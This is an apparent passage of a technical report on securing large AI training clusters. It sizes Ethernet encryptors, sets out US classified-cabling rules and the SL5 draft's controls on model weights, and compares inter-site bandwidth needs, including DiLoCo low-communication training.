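Ethernet encryptors don't have this problem, because they leave no IP header readable. But switches between two such encryptors can't mark packets either, and can only pause traffic or drop packets. This does no harm if a single cable connects the encryptors. A busy encryptor pauses the red switch beside it, and that switch marks the packets itself as its queue grows.

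### Talking to 100,000 endpoints

The smallest encryptor count in the previous section was calculated for one encryptor per network port, with traffic staying encrypted through the switches. Each encryptor then needs a security association with every other encryptor that its accelerator exchanges traffic with.

The General Dynamics data sheet lists a limit of 4,096 security associations for the TACLANE-10G. That is ample for a ring all-reduce, in which each accelerator has only two neighbors, but expert-parallel traffic can have many more destinations, and the scheduler may move a job to different machines after a failure. Putting one encryptor in front of each 72-accelerator rack would reduce the number of peers to about 1,390, which is within the limit. However, the 100,000 accelerator addresses behind those encryptors would still exceed the device's limit of 16,000 destination hosts, and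 each rack would have to share 10 Gb/s among all its accelerators.

The KG-142 is faster but less flexible. It has one mode for a single peer and another for several. The second mode separates connections with virtual LAN (VLAN) tags, which are labels that divide one Ethernet network into many. Viasat doesn't publish the maximum number of peers, but there are only 4,094 usable VLAN tags, so if each peer needs its own, the KG-142 can't serve 100,000 peers. The Xiphra encryptor, a 10 Gb/s device in NATO's catalog, supports a little over 200 associations.

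Encryptors also make it harder for switches to spread traffic. Switches normally use the addresses and port numbers in each packet to send different flows along different paths. Between two encryptors, all flows look like one, so an ordinary switch may send them all down the same path and overload it while others stand idle. MRC, the protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use to route around failures, writes the path into the IPv6 header, but an encryptor at the accelerator's port would hide it from the switches.

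Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* concludes that, in general, MACsec and IPsec lack the features and scalability that scale-out networks need. Engineers can still use them, but IPsec requires special treatment when there are many tunnels. Newer protocols for AI networks leave the routing fields readable.

With certified Ethernet encryptors, the workable layout is to encrypt both ends of every cable, so that each encryptor has exactly one peer and the switches carry unencrypted traffic. A two-layer network of 100,000 accelerators therefore needs 3.2 million KG-142s, not 800,000. Unless Viasat confirms that a KG-142 can handle 1,000 peers, the small cluster of 1,000 accelerators also needs about 4,000 KG-142s instead of one per accelerator, and its switches must sit in a space secure enough for unencrypted traffic.

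### Packets that arrive out of order

Many AI networks now spray packets, sending each one down whichever path is free. This spreads traffic evenly, but packets often arrive out of order, and an encryptor may treat the late ones as an attack.

To detect replays, the receiving encryptor stores the highest sequence number received so far and accepts older packets only if their numbers fall within a window behind it. At 800 Gb/s, a 4,200-byte frame arrives every 42 nanoseconds. If one path is 10 microseconds slower than another, about 240 newer packets can arrive before a delayed one. A window of 64 packets, a common default in IPsec, covers only 2.7 microseconds at this speed, so the encryptor would discard the valid but late packet. The RDMA card would then have to resend it.

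Prioritizing traffic can have the same effect. Seaman warns that if switches between two MACsec devices move some frames ahead of others, the frames left behind can fall outside the window.

The easiest fix is a larger replay window. Hopps notes that large windows need very little memory, since the encryptor only records which packet numbers have arrived and doesn't store the packets. Putting packets back in order takes much more memory. A planner should ask what the maximum window is in packets and divide it by the packet rate to see how much delay it allows. Later, the IETF's *EESP* (2026), a draft successor to IPsec's packet format, could let a sender number the packets on each path separately. Encrypting each cable at both ends avoids the problem, since frames on a single cable stay in order.

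### Packet counters

The encryptor must also change keys before its packet numbers run out. At speed S with frames of B bytes, a 32-bit counter lasts

t = 2^32 × 8B / S

A link carrying 4,200-byte frames would use up the counter in 24 minutes at 100 Gb/s, 6 minutes at 400 Gb/s and 3 minutes at 800 Gb/s. With the smallest Ethernet frames, an 800 Gb/s link would use it up in 3.6 seconds.

Such frequent key changes are risky in a large cluster. With 100,000 encryptors at 800 Gb/s, each with a single peer, there would be over 500 key changes a second. If one finished late, its link would stop and every accelerator in the job might have to wait.

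A 64-bit counter would last about 24,000 years at the same speed. Both IPsec and MACsec have this option, and neither sends the extra 32 bits, because the receiver can work them out, so the longer counter uses no more bandwidth. Viasat's data sheet for the KG-142 doesn't give the length of its counter. Any encryptor for a training network should have the 64-bit version, with key changes on a schedule the operator chooses.

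### Latency

Viasat and General Dynamics both promise "near-zero" latency for their Ethernet encryptors and give no number. The TACLANE-10G merely has "low latency". Makers of commercial encryptors and other European suppliers are more specific:

| Device | Speed | Latency per device | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senetas CN9000 | 100 Gb/s | Under 2 µs | Maker's figure |
| Rohde & Schwarz SITLine ETH-S | 10 Gb/s | At most 4 µs | Maker's figure, 64-byte frames |
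| Thales CN6140 | 10 Gb/s per port | Under 10 µs | Commissioned test |
| Xiphra Core Encryptor 10G | 10 Gb/s | At most 17 µs | Maker's figure, 1,300-byte frames |

The latency figures come from Senetas' *CN9000 Series*, Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S SITLine ETH-S Ethernet-Verschlüsselungsgerät* (2026), Miercom and Beyond Semiconductor. They aren't directly comparable, because latency usually rises with frame size. The best guess for the latency of a certified 100 Gb/s device is a few microseconds, but there seems to be no public measurement of the KG-142.

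A packet crossing a two-layer network travels over four cables. With an encryptor at each end of every cable, it passes through eight encryptors, which add 16 microseconds in total if each adds 2, or 80 if each adds 10. The earlier all-reduce among 1,560 groups takes 3,118 rounds in a ring, and each round has to wait for the one before, so the encryptors would add 0.05 seconds in the fast case and 0.25 in the slow one. The all-reduce takes 0.6 seconds without them, so even in the slow case it could still overlap completely with the 1.3-second backward pass.

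There is less slack when the software splits the gradients into many pieces so that it can start sending early. Sending sixty pieces one after another would repeat the 0.05-second delay sixty times, adding 3 seconds. Communication software can avoid most of this by sending several pieces at once, or by replacing the ring with a tree that needs fewer rounds. The 240 expert-parallel exchanges per pass would take only about 4 milliseconds longer in the fast case, or 2% of the 0.2 seconds they already need at 800 Gb/s.

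Latency can also reduce throughput. With an extra 16 microseconds of delay each way, a sender at 800 Gb/s must have 3.2 megabytes more data in transit before the first acknowledgment returns. If the network card's limit on unacknowledged data is too low to allow this, the card waits for acknowledgments and the link never reaches full speed.

### An acceptance test

RFC 2544, the usual benchmark for network devices, measures loss-free throughput, latency, frame loss and bursts of back-to-back frames. Miercom describes the test as covering frames from 64 to 1,518 bytes. It is a sensible start but misses most of the failures above, because it doesn't use RDMA-sized frames, trigger pauses or reorder packets.

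A better trial uses two racks of accelerators and the switches planned for the real cluster. Engineers first run the traffic without encryptors and record speed, latency, packet loss, pauses and congestion marks. They then insert the encryptors and repeat the same runs:

1. Send frames of every size up to the network's limit. With MACsec and 4,096-byte payloads, throughput should be at least 99% of the baseline.
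2. Have many machines send to one at the same moment. The network should pause or slow them without losing packets.
3. Turn on packet spraying and repeat the first two tests.
4. Keep the links full for at least an hour, which is long enough for a 32-bit counter to run out twice at 100 Gb/s.
5. Train a real model and compare the time per step. Disconnect one encryptor during the run to see whether the job continues, restarts or hangs.

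Each fault produces a fairly distinctive symptom:

| Fault | What operators see | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong protocol | The link never comes up | Compare port types |
| Packets too long | Small messages work, large transfers hang | Send packets of increasing size with splitting disabled |
| Pause frames ignored | Packet loss during bursts only | Compare pause and loss counters on both sides |
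| Encryptor too slow | Machines with unrelated traffic slow down too | Trace the pauses back to their source |
| Congestion marks lost | Long queues, but senders don't slow down | Count marks on the black side and the red side |
| Too many peers | New connections fail as the job grows | Check the number of active security associations |
| Replay window too small | Packet loss starts when spraying is on, even at light load | Read the encryptor's replay counter |
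| Packet counter runs out | Regular stalls, more frequent under heavier traffic | Match the stalls to the key-change log |
| High latency | Small exchanges slow down, large ones barely change | Time small messages with and without encryptors |

A two-rack trial has too few machines to reveal a limit on the number of peers. If the design relies on each encryptor having many peers, the maker should demonstrate an encryptor with as many active associations as the full cluster needs, using a traffic generator to simulate the missing machines.

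## Deciding which links must have certified encryption

The US government lets classified data travel unencrypted inside a space approved for it. A cable that leaves that space needs encryption or a protected run. A cluster in one secure building may therefore need approved encryption only on the few links that leave the building, whereas covering the scale-out network would take 3.2 million encryptors.

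### Inside an approved space

Some of the strictest rules apply to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that needs special handling on top of its classification level. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive usually called ICD 705, allows agencies to process, store, use and discuss SCI only in an accredited facility, or SCIF. The directive doesn't mention encryption, but the manual that implements it, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), has a rule for cables between accredited SCIFs. If these cables carry unencrypted SCI, they must run through a protected distribution system, which is a pipe, duct or similar carrier designed to make tampering obvious.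 The rule doesn't apply to cables that stay inside one SCIF.

The Defense Department's checklist for security inspectors is more explicit. STIG Viewer's *Classified Transmission* (2026) reproduces the June 2026 version, which deals mainly with the military's Secret-level network. Inspectors check for an NSA-approved cryptographic system wherever traffic crosses an area not approved for unprotected transmission. Approved areas are generally SCIFs, along with vaults, secure rooms and controlled access areas rated Secret or higher. A controlled access area is under its owner's direct physical control, and staff escort or continuously watch anyone without authorization.

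A table in CNSS's *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015) shows when data needs a protected run, based on the data's classification and the level to which the area is controlled. Top Secret data needs no protected run in an area controlled to Top Secret, but needs one in an area controlled only to Secret. SCI needs at least a simple protected run even in a Top Secret area.

An agency training a classified model could therefore have the whole hall accredited at the model's classification level and leave all 80 Pb/s of scale-out traffic unencrypted. It couldn't do this in a rented hall that other tenants can enter.

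### Protected cable runs

A protected run is meant more to reveal tampering than to prevent it. CNSS defines two categories. Category 1 is for better-controlled areas and can be a simple metal or heavy PVC pipe, or armored cable. Category 2 is for less-controlled areas and can be a hardened steel conduit, a buried pipe, a line suspended at least 5 meters up between buildings, an alarmed carrier, or a carrier watched around the clock.

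A buried pipe is the most likely choice on a data center campus. It has to be at least 1 meter underground, on land that the government or its contractor owns or leases. In a medium-threat location, the builders also encase it in about 20 centimeters of concrete. If it carries Top Secret data, someone has to walk the route at random times, two to four times a day depending on the threat, and look for signs of digging within 5 meters on either side. An alarmed carrier doesn't need the daily walks, but guards must be able to respond within 15 minutes, and staff have to test the alarm every day.

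CNSS tells planners to weigh the cost of a protected run but gives no figures. That cost depends mostly on the length of the route and hardly at all on how much data the fibers carry, while the cost of encryptors rises with every additional 100 Gb/s. A protected run should therefore be much cheaper than encryptors between two halls of the same cluster, where the distance is short and the traffic enormous.

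CNSS prohibits protected runs in uncontrolled areas, where nobody controls who comes and goes. Traffic there must have encryption approved by the National Manager, who is the NSA's director. This applies to public roads and shared buildings. If an operator controls the first and fourth floors of a building but not the two between them, it has to encrypt the cable from the first floor to the fourth. CNSS also advises against protected runs in high-threat locations and prefers approved encryption for links between separate sites. The agency's authorizing official can accept deviations in writing, so a planner should agree on the layout with that official before buying materials.

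A link over uncontrolled ground needs approved encryption, and the NSA accepts either a certified encryptor or two layers of commercial encryption. NSA's *Capability Packages* includes a two-layer design for joining sites across an untrusted network, and the Deputy National Manager has approved the latest version of that design, from March 2026. Under the general rules, then, no link in a classified cluster has to have a certified encryptor, though individual agencies can set stricter rules.

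### How the weapons laboratories did it

The US Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories have had to connect classified supercomputers at different sites. *Secure Communications*, an undated engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory, requires classified lines that leave a computing facility's security area to use NSA-approved encryption or a protected transmission system.

Daukantas (2000), in *Energy works on high-end supercomputer WANs*, reported plans for a long-distance network that would connect the supercomputers at three sites, have high-speed encryption, and reach 100 Gb/s by 2004. The laboratories later ran a network with encryptors at the edge of each site, between the laboratory's own high-performance network and the long-distance links it leased from Qwest, a telephone company.

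The target date was 13 years before the KG-142 entered service, although the laboratories could have run several slower encryptors in parallel. There seems to be no public description of where encryptors are placed in classified cloud regions.

### The SL5 draft

A private AI company's weights aren't normally classified, so these rules don't apply to them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed proposal for such companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level on a scale the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2024. Security at this level is meant to withstand a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

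The SL5 Task Force, a project at a US nonprofit, wrote the draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is for US AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and new chips take years, so the draft concentrates on work that has to begin early. It is voluntary and is written as additions to NIST's catalog of security controls, the source of labels such as SC-8(1).

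Control SC-7(21) restricts where the weights can be. The company's whole sensitive network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, every system with direct access to the weights, including training and inference systems, sits in a further isolated network called a Weight Enclave. Each enclave must stay in a single facility. A company can have enclaves at several sites but can't connect them directly over a network. The draft doesn't say whether several halls on one campus count as a single facility. If they don't, a cluster spread across the halls couldn't exchange gradients between them at all.

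Control SC-8(1) covers encryption between facilities and between accelerators. For traffic between facilities, the company must install inline encryptors validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. A related control, SC-29, requires at least two in series, from different manufacturers. At the sending site, the first device encrypts the traffic and the second encrypts the result. The receiving site removes the two layers in reverse order. If a spy agency finds a flaw in one manufacturer's firmware, it still has to break the other manufacturer's encryption.

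This arrangement puts at least four devices on every link, and the link stops if any of them fails. At the KG-142's predicted failure rate, each link would stop about once every 4.3 years. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to design backups.

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and accredited private laboratories test products against it. Level 3 is the second-highest of its four levels and requires strong protection against physical tampering. NSA certification is separate from FIPS validation, and Thiergart and colleagues describe it as the higher standard. They say that NSA-certified encryptors may be preferable if the government cooperates, and list as an open question whether FIPS Level 3 is enough against the attackers they have in mind.

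Outsiders can't settle that question, because the NSA's requirements are classified. A FIPS certificate covers a cryptographic module, which may be only part of the device. NSA certification also covers red/black separation and stray emissions. The second encryptor and the draft's requirement for shielded buildings make up for some of the difference.

Within an enclave, SC-8(1) requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send each other over NVLink and similar connections. The chips must do this encryption themselves, because no inline encryptor has an NVLink port. Data must also stay encrypted on its way into the accelerator. The accelerator blocks the host server from the relevant memory before decrypting anything and restores access only after encrypting the results, so an intruder who controls the server sees only ciphertext.

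One demand under SC-8(5) is stricter than the government's own rules because it requires a protected cable run for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if the traffic is already encrypted. Taken literally, this confines the traffic to land the company controls, because the CNSS instruction that the draft cites allows protected runs only there.

### Limiting what can leave

Encryption doesn't stop someone inside the network from sending the weights out through an authorized connection. The draft's answer, in control SC-7(10), is a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The time needed to steal a model is

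t = 8W / R

where W is the size of the weights in bytes and R is the limit in bits per second. A trillion-parameter model with 2 terabytes of weights would take under 3 minutes to leave at 100 Gb/s, 4.4 hours at 1 Gb/s, and just over a year at 500 kb/s. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the year to about three months, usually at some cost in quality, so a cautious operator would set the limit at 125 kb/s.

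Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a specific limit. Their approach works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs from it. At about 4 bytes per token, a 500 kb/s link can carry roughly 16,000 tokens a second, and a large cluster serving a model to a company's researchers could easily produce more. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave.

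A tight limit on the enclave's output bandwidth would make encryptor speed irrelevant for that traffic. Even the TACLANE-Nano, one of the slowest certified encryptors at 100 Mb/s, is 200 times as fast as a 500 kb/s limit requires. But the limit doesn't apply to incoming data, and a large training dataset might need 100 Gb/s.

It also makes training one model at several sites very hard, because anything too big for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites running reinforcement learning exchange gradients once a day by courier. A daily delivery of 2 terabytes averages 185 Mb/s, a decent rate, but a cluster that takes a step every 2 seconds would normally synchronize its gradients 43,200 times between deliveries.

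The paper concedes that training across sites may prove infeasible under its rules, and it asks for evidence on whether several encryptors in series could make long-distance links safe enough. The government's rules allow even Top Secret data to cross public ground with approved encryption, so the paper's ban on links between enclaves may be stricter than necessary. Without the ban, companies training across sites will need much faster encryptors between them.

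### Encrypting inside the building

People who work in the hall can reach the cables despite guards and locked doors. An employee could clip a tap onto a fiber, and a contractor replacing a network card could install one that copies traffic. Technicians would visit the racks often, since Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 accelerators comes to 80 a day, and some of those need a technician at the rack. Implanted hardware can also arrive in a supplier's delivery. An 800 Gb/s link can carry 2 terabytes in 20 seconds, although storing data that quickly would be difficult for a small implant.

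The usual argument against encrypting everything is that controlling people costs less. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires anyone who installs or maintains telecommunications equipment in a SCIF to have the right clearance, or else a cleared escort who understands the equipment. The SL5 draft requires at least two fully vetted people to be present at all times and a constant escort for vendors. A thousand escorts at $200,000 a year each would cost $200 million a year. Encrypting both ends of every scale-out cable would take 3.2 million KG-142s. Even at a tenth of the list price, they would cost about $53 billion, enough to pay the escorts for more than 250 years.

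This reply is more convincing for a government than for a private company. The government can leave traffic unencrypted in a SCIF partly because it has investigated the people inside. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and aren't sure that a company's own accreditation of its building gives meaningful assurance. So a private AI company has more reason than an intelligence agency to encrypt traffic inside the hall.

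Inline encryptors are still a poor way to do it. Traffic inside the switches would be unencrypted, so the encryptors would protect against a tap on a cable but not an implant in a switch, network card or server. They would also make the maintenance problem worse. At the KG-142's predicted failure rate, 3.2 million encryptors would produce about 510 failures a day, over six times as many as the training job already has. For each failure, a technician would have to enter the hall and install another device that somebody could have tampered with.

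Encryption in the accelerators protects data as it passes through the server, network card, switches and cables, without adding extra devices. It doesn't help if someone has tampered with an accelerator, so the draft also calls for companies to inspect hardware and test a sample of accelerators before accepting them.

### Choosing protection for each link

The choice depends mainly on whether the weights are classified and who controls the ground the cable crosses. In the table, "approved space" means space accredited for the model's level, and "approved encryption" means either a certified encryptor or the NSA's two-layer commercial design. The last column is a judgment based on cost and what each method can stop.

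| Link | If the weights are classified | Under the SL5 draft | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up network in a rack | No encryption needed in an approved space | Encryption in the accelerators | Encryption in the chips, where available |
| Scale-out network in one hall | No encryption needed in an approved space | Data encrypted before it leaves the accelerator | Encryption in the chips or network cards; no inline encryptors |
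| Storage network in one hall | No encryption needed in an approved space | Data encrypted except inside the accelerator | Encrypt checkpoints before sending them to storage |
| Front-end network in one hall | No encryption needed in an approved space | No outside connections; limited output from the enclave | Ordinary commercial encryption and a hardware rate limit |
| Between halls on a controlled campus | Protected run or approved encryption | Protected run for enclave traffic; also two encryptors in series if the halls are separate facilities | Protected run for heavy traffic, with commercial encryption where affordable |
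| Across public ground or a shared building, without weights | Approved encryption | Two FIPS-validated encryptors in series | Certified encryptors for a government; two commercial ones for a company |
| Between distant sites, with weights or gradients | Approved encryption | No direct link between enclaves; encrypted drives for large transfers | Certified encryptors for a government; for a company, one site per training run and drives for checkpoints |

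## Sizing encryptors for links between buildings and sites

Certified encryptors are designed for links that cross public ground. In a sponsored AFCEA article, General Dynamics recommends Layer 2 encryptors for moving AI workloads and says intelligence agencies need hundreds of gigabits per second now and will need terabits later. Hundreds of gigabits per second is plenty for copying a model from one site to another, but training one model across several sites can require far more, depending on how often the sites synchronize.

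### Moving a checkpoint

The time to send a model is

t = 8 × P × b / R

where P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes stored for each, and R is the encryptor's speed in one direction in bits per second.

A conventional training run keeps about 16 bytes per parameter in memory. Two of these are gradients, which the program recomputes at every step and doesn't have to save. A checkpoint saves the other 14, which are the 2-byte weight, a more precise 4-byte copy of it, and two 4-byte running averages that the optimizer needs. A trillion-parameter checkpoint is therefore 14 terabytes, or 112 terabits. Finished weights need only 2 bytes per parameter.

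| What crosses the link | Size | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 112 Tb | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Finished weights | 16 Tb | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Dataset of 1 petabyte | 8,000 Tb | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.8 hours |

The last column assumes a TACLANE-ASP with two ES400 modules, which has no public certificate, and a transfer split evenly between the modules. MACsec's extra bytes add about 1% to each transfer time.

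Certified encryptors are easily fast enough to copy checkpoints between sites. A training run normally restarts from a checkpoint in its own building, and the copy at another site is a backup in case that building is lost. One pair of TACLANE-10Gs could send seven full copies a day, and one pair of KG-142s could send three an hour. The TACLANE-10G is slower, but because it is a HAIPE encryptor, it also suits remote sites that have only an ordinary routed connection.

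A pair of KG-142s lists for $333,500 and is predicted to run 8.6 years between failures. Buying a spare pair is sensible because it costs very little compared with the training run.

Moving large datasets is the main reason to buy more speed. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) states that a petabyte takes 22.2 hours to transfer at 100 Gb/s but 0.7 hours at 3.2 Tb/s. Google sells connections to its cloud in increments of 3.2 Tb/s, each made of 400 Gb/s links. Encrypting 3.2 Tb/s would take 32 pairs of KG-142s or four pairs of fully loaded ASPs.

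Over a long link, a fast encryptor can appear slow because the sender is waiting for acknowledgments. Microsoft's Wisconsin site is roughly 700 miles from its Atlanta site, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Light in fiber needs at least 11 milliseconds for the round trip, so a sender at 100 Gb/s has about 140 MB in transit before the first acknowledgment returns. If the transfer program allows only 16 MB of unacknowledged data, it will run at about 11 Gb/s, and a faster encryptor won't help. Sending many files in parallel fixes this. The few microseconds the encryptors add make no difference at this distance.

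### Distributing finished weights

A developer that serves a model from many places has to send the weights to all of them. Google's network connects 43 cloud regions. If one region sent a trillion-parameter model to the other 42 in turn, with each transfer using one pair of 100 Gb/s encryptors, the job would take just under two hours. If every region with a copy sent it on to a region without one, the number of copies would double every 2.7 minutes, and all 43 regions would have one after 16 minutes. The second plan needs encryptors that can switch between several peers, or a separate pair for each route.

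A two-hour transfer is fast enough for a product release. Reinforcement learning needs faster transfers, because one site may update the weights while others run the model to generate practice attempts, and those attempts become less useful as the copies go out of date. One pair of KG-142s could deliver a fresh copy every 2.7 minutes. Sending the weights at 4 bits per parameter would cut the interval to 40 seconds.

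### What operators have built between sites

AI companies install far more capacity between their own data centers. They need several sites because no single one has enough land and power. Koley and Singh write that moving electricity is much harder than moving light through fiber. So the companies build where they can get power and connect the sites.

Microsoft's second Fairwater data center, in Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a dedicated network connects it to the first, in Wisconsin, so that both can work on a single training job. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for this network but doesn't give its bandwidth.

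In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel toured the Atlanta site with Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's head of cloud and AI. Guthrie said that another Fairwater building under construction nearby would join the same "one petabit network". He described the link to Wisconsin as a separate wide-area network and gave no number for it. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that Microsoft planned this wide-area network at over 300 Tb/s, with room to grow beyond 10 Pb/s. This is an outside estimate by analysts at SemiAnalysis.

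Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives the highest disclosed capacity, with an example of 16 to 48 Pb/s between a pair of regions. It describes the network layer that connects data centers and regions into clusters such as the one-gigawatt Prometheus. The lower figure is plausible because Meta typically gives the links into this layer about 1/4.5 of the bandwidth below it, and 1/4.5 of the 80 Pb/s that 100,000 accelerators can send is about 18 Pb/s. Meta secures the links with MACsec but doesn't say how far apart the regions are.

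Google doesn't seem to have published the capacity between its own sites. Google Cloud says it can join more than a million TPUs at multiple sites into one training cluster. Koley and Singh say that traffic on Google's wide-area network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025.

Smaller companies are building such links too. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system from the data center company WhiteFiber that joins sites over 83 kilometers of fiber at 136 Tb/s.

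### Encrypting a petabit per second

The number of pairs is each capacity divided by an encryptor's full-duplex speed. The table uses the published capacities as figures for one direction, but the companies don't specify whether they are. If the companies added both directions together, every count would halve.

| Link | Capacity | KG-142 pairs | TACLANE-ASP pairs, two ES400 modules each |
|---|---|---|---|
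| WhiteFiber, 83 km | 136 Tb/s | 1,360 | 170 |
| Microsoft, between regions, as planned | Over 300 Tb/s | 3,000 | 375 |
| Microsoft, nearby buildings in Atlanta | 1 Pb/s | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| Microsoft, between regions, if expanded | Above 10 Pb/s | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| Meta, one pair of regions | 16–48 Pb/s | 160,000–480,000 | 20,000–60,000 |

At 1 Pb/s, the 1,250 pairs of ASPs would fill 30 racks at each end. Following the SL5 draft's rule of two encryptors in series would double this to 2,500 pairs, or 5,000 chassis. General Dynamics could supply only half of the chassis, because the draft calls for the two layers to come from different manufacturers.

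With the certified KG-142, the same link needs 20,000 boxes. They would cost $3.3 billion at list price, draw 2.8 MW and fail about once every 7.5 hours. One failure would remove a ten-thousandth of the capacity, so the training job should keep running if the switches reroute traffic quickly. The government could just about do this for one very important link, but not for Meta's network, where a single pair of regions would need at least 320,000 KG-142s.

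If a long link carries RDMA traffic that depends on pause frames, the encryptors also need large buffers. For a 700-mile link at 100 Gb/s, each needs about 140 MB. Meta uses switches with deep buffers at the ends of its long cables for the same reason. Viasat doesn't publish the KG-142's buffer size, so a buyer should ask for it or use a protocol that tolerates some packet loss.

### How much the gradients need

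A training run may use only a small part of these networks. In the earlier example, a trillion-parameter model trains on 100,000 accelerators, with a step every 2 seconds. If the accelerators were split evenly between two sites and each exchanged gradients directly with a partner at the other site, the link would carry thousands of copies of much the same information. Engineers can avoid this by adding up the gradients within each site first, so that each site sends the other a single set of gradients, 16 Tb in size.

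The link has to run at 12 Tb/s in each direction to transfer the gradients within the 1.3-second backward pass. That takes 120 pairs of KG-142s or 15 pairs of fully loaded ASPs. The 240 KG-142s would cost $40 million at list price, draw 34 kW, and fail about once every 26 days. So today's certified encryptors can protect ordinary synchronous training between two sites if only gradients cross the link.

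An operator might still want hundreds of terabits per second for several reasons. With the 0.2-second steps of the earlier mixture-of-experts example, the gradients would need 120 Tb/s. Models may also grow. Microsoft says it designed the Fairwater network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and a 100-trillion-parameter model with 2-second steps would need 1.2 Pb/s. In the same interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described splitting the model itself across the Atlanta campus. Activations would then cross between buildings at every layer, and local adding would not reduce them to a single copy.

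### Training that synchronizes rarely

Another way to shrink the traffic is to synchronize less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimizer and no contact with the others.
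3. Site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives the difference Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The sites average their differences. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site copies the result and starts again.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The two decreases average 0.15, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.85. DiLoCo's second optimizer has momentum, so if earlier rounds also lowered the weight, it moves the weight below 0.85. In the original DiLoCo experiments, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

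DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H but doesn't reduce the peak, because the whole model still has to cross the link at the end of each round while the accelerators wait. An encryptor for plain DiLoCo would sit idle for most of the round and then become a bottleneck.

A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, fixes this by cutting the model into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent. Data therefore flows steadily, which suits an encryptor well.

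The latest version from Google, Decoupled DiLoCo, also stops the sites from waiting for each other (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). The sites send fragments to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived once it has heard from a minimum number of sites, which can be as low as one. If there is time, it waits a little longer for slower sites. Sites that have processed more data count for more in the average. The experiments used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment crossed the network at every step.

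The announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a test of this on a real network with a 12-billion-parameter model. Eight groups of accelerators in four US regions trained the model together at about the same speed as eight groups in one data center. The links between regions ran at only 2 to 5 Gb/s, so a TACLANE-10G, certified in 2015, could have encrypted that traffic.

The announcement also says the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call their comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody would attempt conventional training on such slow links without reserving more bandwidth.

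In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, conventional training needed 198 Gb/s to keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gb/s, about 236 times less. The method itself accounts for a factor of about 60. The other factor of 4 arises because Decoupled DiLoCo sent 4-bit numbers while conventional training sent 16-bit ones.

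### The cost in model quality

Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of three sizes both ways and averaged their scores on seven text benchmarks and seven vision benchmarks:

| Parameters | Text, conventional | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, conventional | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
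| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The researchers conclude that Decoupled DiLoCo matches conventional training. That is fair for text, but its vision scores are slightly lower at every model size. The gap may close with more training. When the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as in the table, the vision scores were 58.7 for conventional training and 58.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo. The text scores were 70.1 and 69.8.

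Compression has a sharp limit. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, compressing to 4-bit numbers raised the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.09%, although the average vision score fell by about 2 points. Compressing to 2-bit numbers raised the loss by 32% and ruined the model.

Synchronizing even less often can reduce the trained model's quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can beat conventional training with a few sites, but that for the same amount of computation, its quality falls as the number of sites or the steps between synchronizations increases. In Google's tests, too, quality was slightly lower with 16 groups than with eight. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite one 2025 result, by Acker and colleagues, in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training from the start.

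*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly after each round instead of requiring them to match exactly. Part of the work of combining the copies then happens in the background, so the accelerators wait less and training tolerates communication failures better. The resulting models are comparable to DiLoCo's or nearly as good.

None of these results is for a model near a trillion parameters. Google's largest test used a model about 80 times smaller. The quality gap in the table doesn't grow with model size, which is encouraging, but a developer would want a much larger trial before using the method for a frontier run.

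### Recounting the encryptors

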